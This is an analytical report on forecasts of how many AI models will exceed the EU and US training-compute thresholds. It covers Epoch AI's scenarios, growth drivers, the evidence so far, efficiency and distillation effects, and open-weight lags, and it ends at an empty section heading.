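Epoch AI's median forecast is about 30 notable models above the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030. An earlier forecast was 81 models above that threshold by the end of 2028, and 165 above the EU threshold. Growing training budgets drive most of the increase Epoch forecasts, while cheaper hardware accounts for less than a fifth of the growth in the size of the largest training run. By late 2026, public evidence showed far fewer models above 10^26 FLOP than Epoch had expected, but developers disclose so little that the true number may be much higher.

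### Starting from the world's AI compute

The earlier forecast, from April 2025, starts with the total compute available for AI, which it assumes will grow by a factor of about 4.1 a year. It splits this total between training and other uses, mainly inference (running finished models for users), and then divides the training compute among models of different sizes.

Suppose training in some year uses 10^28 FLOP in total, and a tenth of that goes to models between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP. If a typical model in that range takes 3 × 10^25 FLOP, developers train about 33 of them. Repeating the calculation for each size range above a threshold and adding the results gives the number of new models above it.

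The forecast's 90 per cent confidence interval for the end of 2028 is 103 to 306 models above 10^25 FLOP and 45 to 148 above 10^26. The top of each interval is about three times the bottom, so a regulator that planned for the median could have as little as half or as much as twice the work it expected.

### Epoch's six inputs

Epoch AI starts with the largest training run and projects its compute from three inputs: the money invested in the hardware, the price-performance of that hardware, and the length of the run. For early 2025, it assumes a cluster costing about $3 billion. At $36,000 per H100, the middle of Epoch's price range, that buys about 83,000 chips. If they run for 100 days at 40 per cent of their 16-bit peak, they perform

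83,000 × (990 × 10^12) × 0.4 × (8.64 × 10^6) ≈ 2.8 × 10^26 FLOP.

Grok-3, released in February 2025, took an estimated 4.6 × 10^26, so the starting point is about right.

The other three inputs determine how many models come near the largest run and how many are much smaller. The first is the typical distribution of training compute among models released between 2010 and 2024, measured as a fraction of the largest run. The second is a projected number of models with more than a tenth of the largest run's compute, and Epoch adjusts the top of the distribution to match it. The third is the total number of notable models released each year. The forecast draws that many models at random from the distribution and counts those above the threshold.

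Epoch's database classes a model as notable if it sets a record on a recognised test, is widely used or cited, is historically important, or costs a lot to train. The forecast includes only models whose training compute outsiders can estimate. It counts each new base model once, however many versions the developer later builds from it.

Three of the inputs differ between Epoch's scenarios.

| | Conservative | Median | Aggressive |
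|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest cluster in 2030 | $30 billion | $200 billion | $1 trillion |
| Notable models released in 2030 | 68 | 162 | 310 |
| Of these, models with over a tenth of the largest run's compute | 3 | 11 | 56 |
| Models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 | About 10 | About 30 | About 80 |
| Models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2030 | 61 | 235 | 528 |

In the conservative scenario, companies finish the clusters they were already building in 2025 but build no bigger ones, perhaps because AI progress disappoints. In the aggressive scenario, investors expect AI to automate much of the economy and pay for far more hardware. Epoch considers the two scenarios plausible extremes but gives no probability that the true number will fall between them.

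Epoch also checked whether the world could supply enough electricity for all these runs. Its median scenario first included a $300 billion cluster in 2030, but Epoch cut this to $200 billion because the scenario would have needed too much power. The revised scenario still needs about 50 gigawatts for training, roughly half the power Epoch expected all AI data centres to have by then. The aggressive scenario needs about 700 gigawatts, which Epoch calls plausible but unlikely.

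The two forecasts differ by more than their headline numbers do, because those numbers are for different dates. Epoch's median forecast is 80 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2028 and 235 by the start of 2030. At a constant growth rate, that implies about 137 at the end of 2028, near the top of the earlier forecast's interval. This is surprising because Epoch counts only notable models with known compute, which should make its number the lower of the two.

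### Money, chips and time

In Epoch AI's median scenario, investment in the largest run grows by a factor of about 3 a year, price-performance by 1.3, and the length of the run by 1.13. The compute of the largest run therefore grows by

3 × 1.3 × 1.13 ≈ 4.4 times a year.

Epoch's text gives 4.6, and the difference comes from rounding. Because the factors multiply, each one's share of the growth is its logarithm divided by the logarithm of their product, 4.4. Investment, with a factor of 3, supplies about 74 per cent of the growth, price-performance about 18 per cent and longer runs about 8 per cent.

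These shares are approximate because Epoch inferred the growth in investment. It divided the historical growth in training compute by the trends in hardware and run length, so the investment figure also includes any other source of growth, such as better utilisation. When Epoch measured spending itself, spreading the cost of each cluster over its working life, it found growth of 2.4 times a year. At that rate, spending would account for about 59 per cent of a 4.4-fold growth in compute.

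The $200 billion cluster doesn't quite fit threefold annual growth in investment either. Investment that began at $3 billion at the start of 2025 and tripled every year would pass $200 billion in late 2028. To reach $200 billion at the start of 2030, it needs to grow only 2.3-fold a year. The largest run would then grow 3.4-fold a year, with investment supplying about 69 per cent of that growth and falling hardware prices about 21 per cent. Investment is the largest driver under any of these figures.

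For a small developer, the shares can be very different. Suppose a company can spend $50 million on a run, and a run at the American threshold costs $140 million, as estimated earlier at $2 per chip-hour. If its budget never grows, it has to wait for cheaper hardware, which takes almost four years if compute per dollar grows 1.3 times a year. If its budget also triples every year, it can cross in about nine months.

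### Which inputs change the forecast most

Epoch AI tested its forecast by moving one input at a time from its lowest value to its highest, holding the others fixed, and recording the change in the number of models above 10^26 FLOP. The number of models near the largest run had the greatest effect in 2025, because the threshold was also near the largest run. This input hardly matters by 2030, because the largest run will be so far above 10^26 FLOP that most models over the threshold won't be close to that run.

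The spread of compute across models and the total number of models had large effects on the predicted count throughout. Using the spread from an unusual year can change that count by up to a factor of two. Investment had a smaller but still significant effect, and Epoch describes hardware efficiency and training time as unimportant to its predictions.

"Unimportant" here means that Epoch's uncertainty about hardware barely changes the count, not that the count would be the same without better hardware. Epoch is fairly confident that price-performance will keep growing at about the historical rate, but it is much less certain about investment. Its uncertainty about hardware and run length spans a factor of 3 to 10. For investment in 2030 it gives a factor of about 300, although the clusters in its scenarios differ by a factor of only 33. If price-performance stopped improving, which is outside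 the range Epoch tested, the largest run after five years would be 3.7 times smaller than it would otherwise be.

Algorithmic progress is not one of the six inputs, so better algorithms can change the count only by changing what developers choose to train. Epoch found little evidence about how they affect investment and saw arguments in both directions. If capabilities level off at some amount of effective compute, faster progress brings developers to that plateau sooner, and investment probably slows. If no plateau is in sight, each new generation of models is worth more, and investment might accelerate. Epoch notes that algorithms have improved as hardware spending has grown in recent years, which gives the second possibility some support.

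### Why the count accelerates but does not grow exponentially

Epoch AI forecasts that the number of models above a fixed threshold will grow by a larger amount each year, but more slowly than exponentially. Epoch does not derive this pattern. The explanation below is an inference, and it assumes for simplicity that each year developers release about the same number of models in every order of magnitude of training compute below the largest run.

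Call that number m. If the largest run is one order of magnitude above the threshold, m new models cross it that year, and if the largest run is two orders above, 2m cross it. In general,

new models above the threshold = m × log₁₀(largest run ÷ threshold).

When the largest training run grows by a constant factor each year, its logarithm grows by a constant amount. The number of new models crossing the threshold each year therefore also rises by a constant amount, and the cumulative total grows roughly with the square of time.

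The earlier forecast is for 14 to 16 new models a year within one order of magnitude of the largest run, so the table uses 15 for m. It also uses Epoch's growth rate of 4.6 times a year, which is two-thirds of an order of magnitude. The last column shows what would happen if the total tripled every year.

| Year after the first crossing | Orders of magnitude between threshold and largest run | New models above the threshold | Total | Total if it tripled yearly |
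|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 1.33 | 20 | 30 | 30 |
| 3 | 2.00 | 30 | 60 | 90 |
| 4 | 2.67 | 40 | 100 | 270 |
| 5 | 3.33 | 50 | 150 | 810 |

If the first year is 2025, when Grok-3 crossed the American threshold, the total reaches 100 at the end of 2028. The earlier forecast's median for that date is 81. Because the value of m comes from that same forecast, the two totals should be fairly close, and their agreement is not independent evidence.

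The rule also explains the gap between the two thresholds. The EU threshold is one order of magnitude lower, so 15 more models cross it each year than cross the American one, or 60 more from 2025 to 2028. By the end of 2024, 22 models had already crossed the EU threshold and none had crossed the American one. The total difference at the end of 2028 is therefore 82 models, close to the gap of 84 between the earlier forecast's medians.

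Under this rule, the total is proportional to the logarithm of the yearly growth factor, so each driver's share of the growth in the largest run is also its share of the count. Without cheaper hardware, the total after five years would be about 123 models instead of 150, or 18 per cent lower. Without growth in investment, it would be about 39 models. A temporary jump in prices would reduce the total by less than either of these. The 58 per cent rise in the cost of renting B300 chips is a fifth of an order of magnitude. Even if it cut the compute of every run in proportion, only about three fewer models would cross the threshold each year.

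Epoch's count grows faster than this rule for a while. Its median projection rises by about 20 models in 2026, 50 in 2027 and an average of 78 a year in 2028 and 2029. One reason is that the number of notable models grows by 18 per cent a year, so m is not constant. Another is that developers train many more models with far less compute than the largest run than with close to the same amount, and as training compute grows, a fixed threshold eventually covers these smaller models too.

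The total number of notable models also limits how many can cross the threshold. If annual releases grow by 18 per cent a year to reach 162 in 2030, developers would release about 500 notable models from 2025 to 2029, and Epoch's median forecast puts almost half of them above 10^26. Once nearly every new notable model is above the threshold, the number crossing it each year can grow only as fast as the number of notable models released. Growth would then be exponential, but at 18 per cent a year instead of the threefold increase that Epoch forecasts for 2026.

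### The forecasts against the evidence so far

With a month left in 2026, two to four models are known to have exceeded 10^26 FLOP. That is well below Epoch's projections for the start of 2027, which are about 10 models in its conservative scenario and 30 at the median.

The largest known training run, Grok 4, has also fallen behind. If the record had grown 4.4-fold a year after Grok-3, it would have reached about 4.8 × 10^27 FLOP by September 2026, roughly ten times what Grok 4 used. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. But Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) acknowledges that there is little data on closed models after early 2025, so that trend is weak evidence about the past year and a half.

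Undisclosed runs may explain much of the shortfall. In 100 days at 40 per cent utilisation, Anthropic's data centre in Indiana could perform about 2.4 × 10^27 FLOP, or about twice that with 8-bit numbers. An undisclosed run could therefore have barely kept up with the trend if the company had used the whole site for it for more than three months. More likely, the largest run has fallen somewhat behind the trend, even if several undisclosed models are above 10^26 FLOP.

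Forecasts of this kind have been slightly early before. In April 2024, Rahman and colleagues calculated that the top models would pass 10^26 FLOP that year if training compute kept growing fourfold a year. Grok-3 passed that level in February 2025.

The limited evidence fits the forecasts better at the EU threshold. Developers announced 11 models above 10^25 FLOP in the first five months of 2025, a rate of about 26 a year, close to the 25 that the simple rule gives for that year. The rule would put the total at about 82 by the end of 2026, but no published count is recent enough to check this.

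To test its method, Epoch AI fitted it to data up to 2022 and predicted how many new models would exceed each of four high compute thresholds in 2024. The predictions were off by 5 models on average. With data only up to 2019, they were off by 8.5. The test extended the past trend in training compute instead of deriving that trend from investment and hardware prices, so it doesn't measure how well Epoch can forecast those inputs.

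Errors in the compute estimates limit any such test. Epoch AI labels its estimates "confident" if it believes they are within a factor of 3 of the truth, "likely" if within 10 and "speculative" if within 30. If every estimate were too low by a factor of 3, or about half an order of magnitude, the simple rule implies that the count would miss about seven models a year.

### What could slow the growth

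Spending on compute has grown roughly as Epoch assumed. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, around three times as much as in 2025. Anthropic's compute spending is growing faster, quadrupling each year, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. Since the largest known training run has barely grown over the same period, most of this money must be going to undisclosed runs or to something other than large training runs.

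Inference is taking a growing share of compute, which can slow the growth in training compute but did not stop it at OpenAI in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its compute about evenly between inference and research and development that year, whereas research and development had the larger share in 2024. But OpenAI's total compute also roughly quadrupled. Even if research and development had used all of OpenAI's compute in 2024, half of the 2025 total would have been about twice as much.

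Experiments take a larger share of the compute that could go to final training runs. In 2024, most of OpenAI's research compute went to experiments and other research, and Epoch sees the same pattern at other companies. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, describes companies using large amounts of compute to find out which training recipes work best. An Anthropic researcher quoted in the article considers such tests essential before a company commits to a long and expensive run. If companies do more testing and fewer final runs, their compute can keep growing without many more models crossing a threshold.

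Reinforcement learning and other post-training could raise or lower the number of models counted. A developer that spends a year improving one base model may release several products from it, but Epoch counts only one model, so its count would fall if developers trained fewer new base models. The legal count could still rise, because the laws include post-training compute in a model's total. A developer that uses 7 × 10^25 FLOP for pre-training and 4 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning has a model with a total of 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP, just above the American threshold.

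Chip supply could become a limit later in the decade. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20 per cent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. Their compute has been growing about fourfold a year, while the world's tripled in 2025. If they started at 20 per cent and both rates held, their share would reach about 40 per cent after two and a half years and 80 per cent after five. After that, their compute could grow only about as fast as the world's.

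To keep up fourfold growth at that point, the whole industry would have to more than double its spending on chips and data centres every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch thinks this would be feasible only if AI began to speed up economic growth dramatically.

The world's supply of computing power is already growing more slowly than the earlier forecast assumed. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI, while the forecast had total compute growing 4.1-fold a year. If the largest training run also grew 2.5-fold a year, the number of new models under the simple rule would rise by 6 each year instead of the 10 in the table, for a five-year total of 90 instead of 150.

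The largest developers have enough chips to train many models above today's thresholds. The five companies with the most computing power for frontier AI had the equivalent of about 6.1 million H100s at the end of 2025, according to the sum of Epoch AI's median estimates. If they used a tenth of that for final training runs, at 40 per cent utilisation, they could perform about 7.7 × 10^27 FLOP in a year. That is enough for 76 runs of 10^26 FLOP, but Epoch's median forecast is that only about 20 new models will cross that threshold in 2026. How many models these five companies train above the threshold therefore depends mainly on how many large models they choose to train.

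### From models to developers

Neither total can be converted directly into a number of developers, because one company could train several of the models. Epoch AI leaves a forecast of the number of developers to future work, and its method doesn't track who trains each model.

The published list for the EU threshold has 33 models from 12 developers, an average of 2.75 each. If the same ratio applied to the 235 models in Epoch's median forecast, about 85 developers would have a model above 10^26 FLOP by 2030. If the same 12 developers trained them all, each would have about 20. Both outcomes fit Epoch's forecast equally well. Early 2025 was closer to the second outcome, since Huawei was the only new developer above the EU threshold.

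Large companies can also repeatedly train models above the thresholds at little extra cost, because the clusters they built for their biggest runs can handle smaller ones. Hardware prices matter more to newcomers, so Epoch's finding that hardware efficiency is unimportant applies only to the number of models.

The concentration of chips also affects how many models cross the thresholds. In Epoch's conservative scenario, only one or two developers still pay for the largest training runs, yet 61 models are above 10^26 FLOP by 2030. If a few companies rent most of the available chips, they may train more models above the threshold while other developers find it harder to train any. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic agreed in 2026 to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre. xAI had trained Grok-3 on the first phase of that site. The deal moved the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s from one developer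 above the threshold to another that is probably above it too.

Forecasts are also most likely to miss small newcomers. In May 2025, Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models that were probably above 10^23 FLOP, but only 84 were notable and had a compute estimate. Epoch AI warns that the true count could be at least four times its forecast for thresholds 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the largest training run. In the median scenario, the largest run will be more than 1,000 times the 10^26 FLOP threshold by 2030.

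The gap may be smaller at 10^26 than it was at 10^23, because Epoch's criteria also count a model as notable if it cost over $1 million to develop. A run of 10^23 FLOP costs about $140,000 at $2 per chip-hour, but a run of 10^26 will probably still cost tens of millions of dollars in 2030. Nearly every model above the American threshold should therefore qualify as notable, though Epoch's forecast will still miss models whose developers reveal too little to estimate their compute.

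## Do efficiency gains lead developers to train above the threshold or below it?

Better algorithms have led developers to train both above and below the threshold. Total spending on AI compute has risen as algorithms improved, but leading developers haven't always used the extra compute for bigger final training runs. OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5. Among open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, some of the strongest of 2026 appear to have been trained with just less compute than the EU threshold, and at least one was probably trained with more.

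### Saving the compute or spending it

Suppose a developer trains a model with 2 × 10^25 FLOP, which costs about $28 million at $2 per chip-hour, and a new method then makes each FLOP four times as effective. The developer could build an equally good model with 5 × 10^24 FLOP for $7 million and fall below the EU threshold. It could also spend the same $28 million to get four times the effective compute and remain covered.

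The larger run wastes $21 million if customers will pay only for the old capability. If a better model would bring in another $50 million, the larger run is worth its cost, and an even larger one might be too.

Some developers have little choice about how much compute they use. The team behind A.X K2, a model from a South Korean government project, had 512 Nvidia B200 chips for about 70 days. According to the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), the team treated this as a fixed compute budget and designed the model to fit. At 40 per cent utilisation, the chips could perform about 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP. A better algorithm would have improved the model without bringing its training compute closer to the threshold.

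### The rebound argument

When DeepSeek-V3 matched much more expensive models, Epoch AI argued that AI companies would buy more chips, while many commentators predicted they would buy fewer. Others, including Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella, had cited the Jevons paradox, in which using a resource more efficiently increases total consumption of it. Epoch considers the paradox a poor guide because the effect varies between markets. More efficient use of water has often increased consumption, but better fuel economy in cars has mostly saved money.

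Epoch bases its own argument on the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how readily buyers switch to a good when it becomes cheaper relative to others. Cheaper AI takes a larger share of spending if the elasticity between AI and other goods is above 1, and a smaller share if it is below 1. In the standard economic model, when AI becomes k times cheaper, the ratio of spending on AI to spending on everything else is multiplied by k^(σ − 1), where σ is the elasticity.

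Suppose a company spends $10 million on AI services and $90 million on staff. Better algorithms then cut the price of the services to a quarter, while the price of compute and the company's $100 million total budget stay the same.

| Elasticity | New spending on AI | AI services bought, relative to before | Compute used, relative to before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $5.3 million | 2.1 times | 0.5 times |
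| 1 | $10 million | 4 times | The same |
| 2 | $30.8 million | 12.3 times | 3.1 times |

With an elasticity of 0.5, the company buys twice as much AI, but its compute use halves. With an elasticity of 2, it replaces so much staff time with AI that its compute use triples.

Epoch's main evidence that AI has a high elasticity is that spending on AI compute rose more than a thousandfold while algorithms were improving quickly. This refutes the claim that better algorithms always reduce spending, but it can't show how much companies would have spent without the improvements, because investors may have had other reasons to put money into AI.

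The history of ordinary computers supports both sides. Spending on computing infrastructure grew from a negligible share of the economy in 1959 to about 1 per cent in 2000, as computation became vastly cheaper. The share then declined, even though prices kept falling. Epoch suggests that consumer markets had become saturated, since someone who already has a phone gains little from a second one.

Epoch expects that better algorithms will not reduce spending on compute if AI can do people's jobs. Wages make up about 60 per cent of the American economy and computing hardware about 0.6 per cent, so a technology that replaced workers could justify a hundredfold increase in spending on compute. Epoch accepts that better algorithms will eventually reduce spending if AI stalls near the level of today's chatbots, so the rebound argument depends on a forecast of AI's capabilities.

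Even if the argument is right, a regulator can't use it to predict how many models will cross a threshold, because it concerns all spending on compute, including spending on experiments and on running finished models. A company could triple its total compute and still keep every final training run below 10^25 FLOP.

### DeepSeek and other open-weight developers

DeepSeek-V3, the best-known case of high capability from little training compute, used a third of the EU threshold, but DeepSeek didn't stay at that level. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company's report on its next generation, describes a larger model, V4-Pro, that uses 49 billion parameters for each token and trained on 33 trillion tokens. The usual formula gives

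6 × (49 × 10^9) × (33 × 10^12) ≈ 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP.

That is three times as much as V3 and only 3 per cent below the EU threshold, but it covers pre-training alone. Afterwards, DeepSeek trained separate expert models for fields such as mathematics and coding, then trained a single model to imitate them. If 3 × 10^23 FLOP of this later work counts, V4-Pro is above the threshold. The European Commission does not count the training of a parent model in distillation, so the total depends on whether DeepSeek's experts qualify as parents. The formula is also approximate, and a 3 per cent margin is much smaller than the 30 per cent error the Commission allows.

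DeepSeek released a smaller model, V4-Flash, at the same time. Its pre-training took about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, compared with Epoch's estimate of 4.2 × 10^24 for the earlier DeepSeek-V3.2. In DeepSeek's own tests, V4-Flash beat V3.2 on most benchmarks even before post-training. The company used its better methods to train one model with less compute, while training another with more compute than it had ever used before.

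Moonshot, another Chinese developer, has also used its efficiency gains to build a larger model. *Kimi K2* (2025) reports 32 billion parameters per token and 15.5 trillion training tokens, or about 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP. Its successor K3 is about 2.5 times as compute-efficient, according to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, but uses 104.2 billion parameters per token. Trained on the same amount of text, K3 would need more than three times K2's compute.

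The table shows how much pre-training text would bring each model to the EU threshold. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes an unrelated open-weight model. In its developers' tests, the model ranks first or second among open-weight models on most benchmarks for coding and for agentic tasks, which require using tools.

| Model | Parameters used per token | Tokens needed to reach 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
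| Kimi K3 | 104.2 billion | 16 trillion |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49 billion | 34 trillion |
| A.X K2 | 33 billion | 51 trillion |
| K2-Horizon | 23 billion | 72 trillion |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 13 billion | 128 trillion |

K3 would cross the threshold with only slightly more training text than Moonshot used for K2. With the 33 trillion tokens that DeepSeek used for V4-Pro, it would reach 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, so it is probably above the threshold. K2-Horizon is probably below, because it would need more than twice as many tokens as V4-Pro to cross the threshold.

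### GPT-5

OpenAI had more money than any of these developers and still reduced its final training run. Transformer calculates that GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP for pre-training if OpenAI had followed the pattern of its earlier models. Epoch AI speculatively estimates that training GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the EU threshold but below the American one.

Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes the reduction to the new post-training methods behind reasoning models, which improve performance about as much as a tenfold increase in pre-training. In Epoch's illustration, a model that used to need $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training needs $20 million and $2 million with the new methods, so the total falls from $202 million to $22 million.

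OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch thinks OpenAI lacked the time, because the methods needed a lot of testing and specially collected data, and testing is slower on a larger model. Competitors were also gaining, especially in coding. OpenAI's projected spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. So OpenAI saved compute on the final run while its total compute rose substantially, much of it for experiments that don't count toward a threshold.

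Epoch expects this to be temporary. When post-training is 1 per cent of a model's compute, a developer can increase it tenfold and add only about 9 per cent to the total. After a second tenfold increase, post-training uses about as much compute as pre-training, and further growth raises the total quickly. According to one estimate that Epoch cites, developers can make a tenfold increase every four months. Epoch therefore predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, but public compute estimates have not yet confirmed the prediction.

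Epoch found that in the two and a half years after GPT-4, most state-of-the-art models used less than three times GPT-4's training compute. This put them below 6.3 × 10^25 FLOP, and so below the American threshold, even as the largest runs grew about fivefold a year. Grok 4 and other very large runs can therefore be misleading about how much compute the best models need.

### Capability that training compute leaves out

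Distillation can add a lot of capability for very little training compute. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes that about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek's early reasoning model. For a student with 32 billion parameters, training on that many tokens takes

6 × (32 × 10^9) × (4 × 10^9) ≈ 7.7 × 10^20 FLOP,

which is less than a ten-thousandth of the EU threshold. Generating the tokens with R1 would add about 3 × 10^20 FLOP, but the student's EU total would leave out the roughly 4 × 10^24 FLOP that DeepSeek used to train R1.

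The 32-billion-parameter student scored 72.6 per cent on AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems, compared with R1's 79.8 per cent. A student with 1.5 billion parameters scored only 28.9 per cent, so a developer can't shrink a model indefinitely without losing abilities. Distilled models may also do better on familiar tests than they do in general. Allowing for these problems, Epoch guesses that distillation can cut compute several-fold across a broad range of abilities, and by much more for narrow ones.

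A follower can learn from a stronger model using only its outputs, without access to its parameters. Anthropic has accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on outputs from its Claude models. Epoch thinks MiniMax might have obtained about 100 billion tokens this way. Training a model the size of V4-Pro on that much text would take about 3 × 10^22 FLOP, or 0.3 per cent of the EU threshold. A leader can make this harder by withholding its strongest models or offering them only to selected customers.

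Compute used to answer questions doesn't count toward the threshold unless the developer uses the answers for training. In one simple account of the tradeoff, doubling a model's training compute and halving the compute it uses per answer leaves its performance unchanged. A developer could then stay below the EU threshold by training with 5 × 10^24 FLOP instead of 2 × 10^25, and get the same performance by letting the model use four times as much compute per answer.

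DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored about as well on reasoning tests as GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro when DeepSeek let it reason at length. V4-Flash uses 13 billion parameters per token, compared with V4-Pro's 49 billion, so it can generate almost four times as many tokens with about the same compute. But it still did worse than V4-Pro on the hardest agentic tasks and on tests of knowledge, where longer reasoning can't supply facts that a model never learned.

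### Why small budgets might catch up

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that large budgets will eventually give a developer little advantage. They compare a leader whose budget grows about 3.6-fold a year with a "meek" developer who always spends $1,000. Both start with $1,000 in about 2017. Hardware then becomes 1.4 times better each year and algorithms 2.8 times better, with equal benefit to both developers. Each model's error follows the scaling law

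L = 1.7 + 1070 × C^(−0.155),

where C is effective compute. No amount of compute brings the error below 1.7, and each tenfold increase in C removes about 30 per cent of the error above that level. At first, the leader's extra spending opens a gap. Later, the leader has almost no error left to remove, while the other developer keeps improving as hardware and algorithms do.

The table applies these assumptions over 15 years, starting from the paper's figure of about 10^17 FLOP per dollar.

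| Years since start | Leader's budget | Leader's training compute | Meek developer's training compute | Gap in error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | 10^20 | 10^20 | 0 |
| 3 | $46,000 | 1.3 × 10^22 | 2.7 × 10^20 | 0.20 |
| 5 | $580,000 | 3.1 × 10^23 | 5.4 × 10^20 | 0.18 |
| 10 | $340 million | 9.8 × 10^26 | 2.9 × 10^21 | 0.09 |
| 15 | $200 billion | 3.1 × 10^30 | 1.6 × 10^22 | 0.03 |

The gap between the leader's model and the meek developer's peaks after a little over three years. By year 15, the meek developer's model predicts text almost as well as the leader's, even though it is trained with less than 10^23 FLOP, the EU's indicative threshold for general-purpose models. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on total compute may not stop the most advanced capabilities from becoming widely available.

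A small gap in error can still matter. The paper includes a formula for how much text an ideal observer would need to tell which of two models predicts it better. The observer would need about 13 tokens with a gap of 0.20 and about 80 with a gap of 0.03, which is still only a paragraph. The leader's advantage also lasts longer if a task requires several correct answers in a row. And a model may need to learn a whole skill, such as arithmetic, to predict a tiny share of all text.

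The result also depends on both developers gaining equally from new algorithms, but *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, another paper led by Gundlach, presents evidence that small runs gain much less. It estimates a 20-fold gain over a decade for tiny runs. If the meek developer's algorithms improved only that much while the leader's kept improving 2.8-fold a year, the gap after ten years would be about 0.30 instead of 0.09. This is a pessimistic case, because runs of 10^20 FLOP may gain more than tiny ones.

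The convergence applies to models that learn to predict a fixed body of human text. Gundlach and colleagues are unsure whether it holds for reinforcement learning or synthetic data, which can teach a model skills that are rare or absent in human writing. In competitive settings, such as games, a developer with growing compute might keep extending its lead. The historical evidence is also mixed. Cheap-to-run models have been catching up with the best models, but when Gundlach and colleagues used model size as a rough stand-in for training compute, the gap appeared to stay constant or even grow.

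### Why large budgets might stay ahead

*Keeping up with the GPTs* examines whether a developer can compete using a tenth of the leaders' compute. A gap that large is realistic, since Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Epoch considers three ways to close the gap and doubts that they are enough.

Leaders have an advantage in inventing better algorithms, because experiments need compute and leaders can pay researchers more. Followers can copy their discoveries, as several developers did when they built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first, but leaders can copy published methods too. A follower that learns of a discovery on the day a model is released might still need three months for a new training run, and the leaders keep improving in the meantime. Of invention, copying and distillation, only distillation clearly helps followers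 more than leaders, and Epoch thinks it closes part, but not all, of a tenfold gap.

This view and the meek-models result could both be right, because a developer with little compute may eventually match any particular capability while the biggest spenders still reach each new one first. Gundlach and colleagues themselves describe a "governance window" in which only large organisations have the most powerful models and regulators can concentrate on them, and for a compute threshold, how long that window lasts matters as much as whether it closes.

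### How far behind open-weight models are

Measurements from 2026 put the leading open-weight models roughly four to seven months behind the best closed ones. Epoch AI compared them using its Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests into one number. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model available and found the last date on which no closed model was significantly better. The average lag was four months, or six if the open-weight model must score higher than the closed one.

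The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model Zhipu released in June 2026, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models from four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months for earlier open-weight models. CAISI, an American government testing body, judged GLM-5.2 probably the best open-weight model for cyber tasks at its release, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists two further measurements, from September and October 2026.

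| Source | What it measured | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | General capability | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| AISI, June 2026 model | Cyber tasks | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Furniture assembly from photographs | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber tasks | 6 to 7 months |

Epoch warns that its general figure may be too low. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them more heavily to public ones. Developers of closed models also don't always release their best models, which leaves those models out of the comparison.

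All of these lags measure the age of the closed model that an open-weight model now matches, not how long it will take to match today's best closed model. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* draws this distinction. In April 2026, AISI saw some of its largest jumps in cyber capability so far, from the closed models Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. In June, GLM-5.2 matched models from before those jumps, so its lag gives little indication of how soon an open-weight model will match the April ones.

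The lags also measure capability rather than training compute, so an open-weight model could catch up in four months with a tenth of the leader's compute or with twice as much. Epoch's data includes compute estimates for some models, so a rough comparison is possible.

| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Capabilities Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 126 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 133 |
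| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 | 147 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 150 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148 |

Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 is below the EU threshold but scores about the same as Grok 4, which is above the US threshold and used about 86 times as much compute. Epoch thinks Grok 4 was probably inefficient for its size, but K2.5 also scored within two points of GPT-5, well inside the margin of error, with about a tenth of the compute. K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5. The compute figures for Grok 4 and GPT-5 are speculative.

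Open-weight models can exceed the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP, as Llama 3.1 405B did in 2024. Kimi K3 probably does too. If so, the best open-weight models are no longer the best models below the threshold, and models below it could be further behind the leaders than the published lags for open-weight models suggest.

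## Does a fixed threshold become unworkable, and in what way?

A fixed threshold can fail by covering too many developers, including some whose models are far behind the frontier, or by missing models as capable as those it was written to cover. Both are already happening at the EU threshold. More staff would help a regulator with the first failure but do little about the second. The second failure is most damaging to international agreements that limit training.

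### Both failures at once

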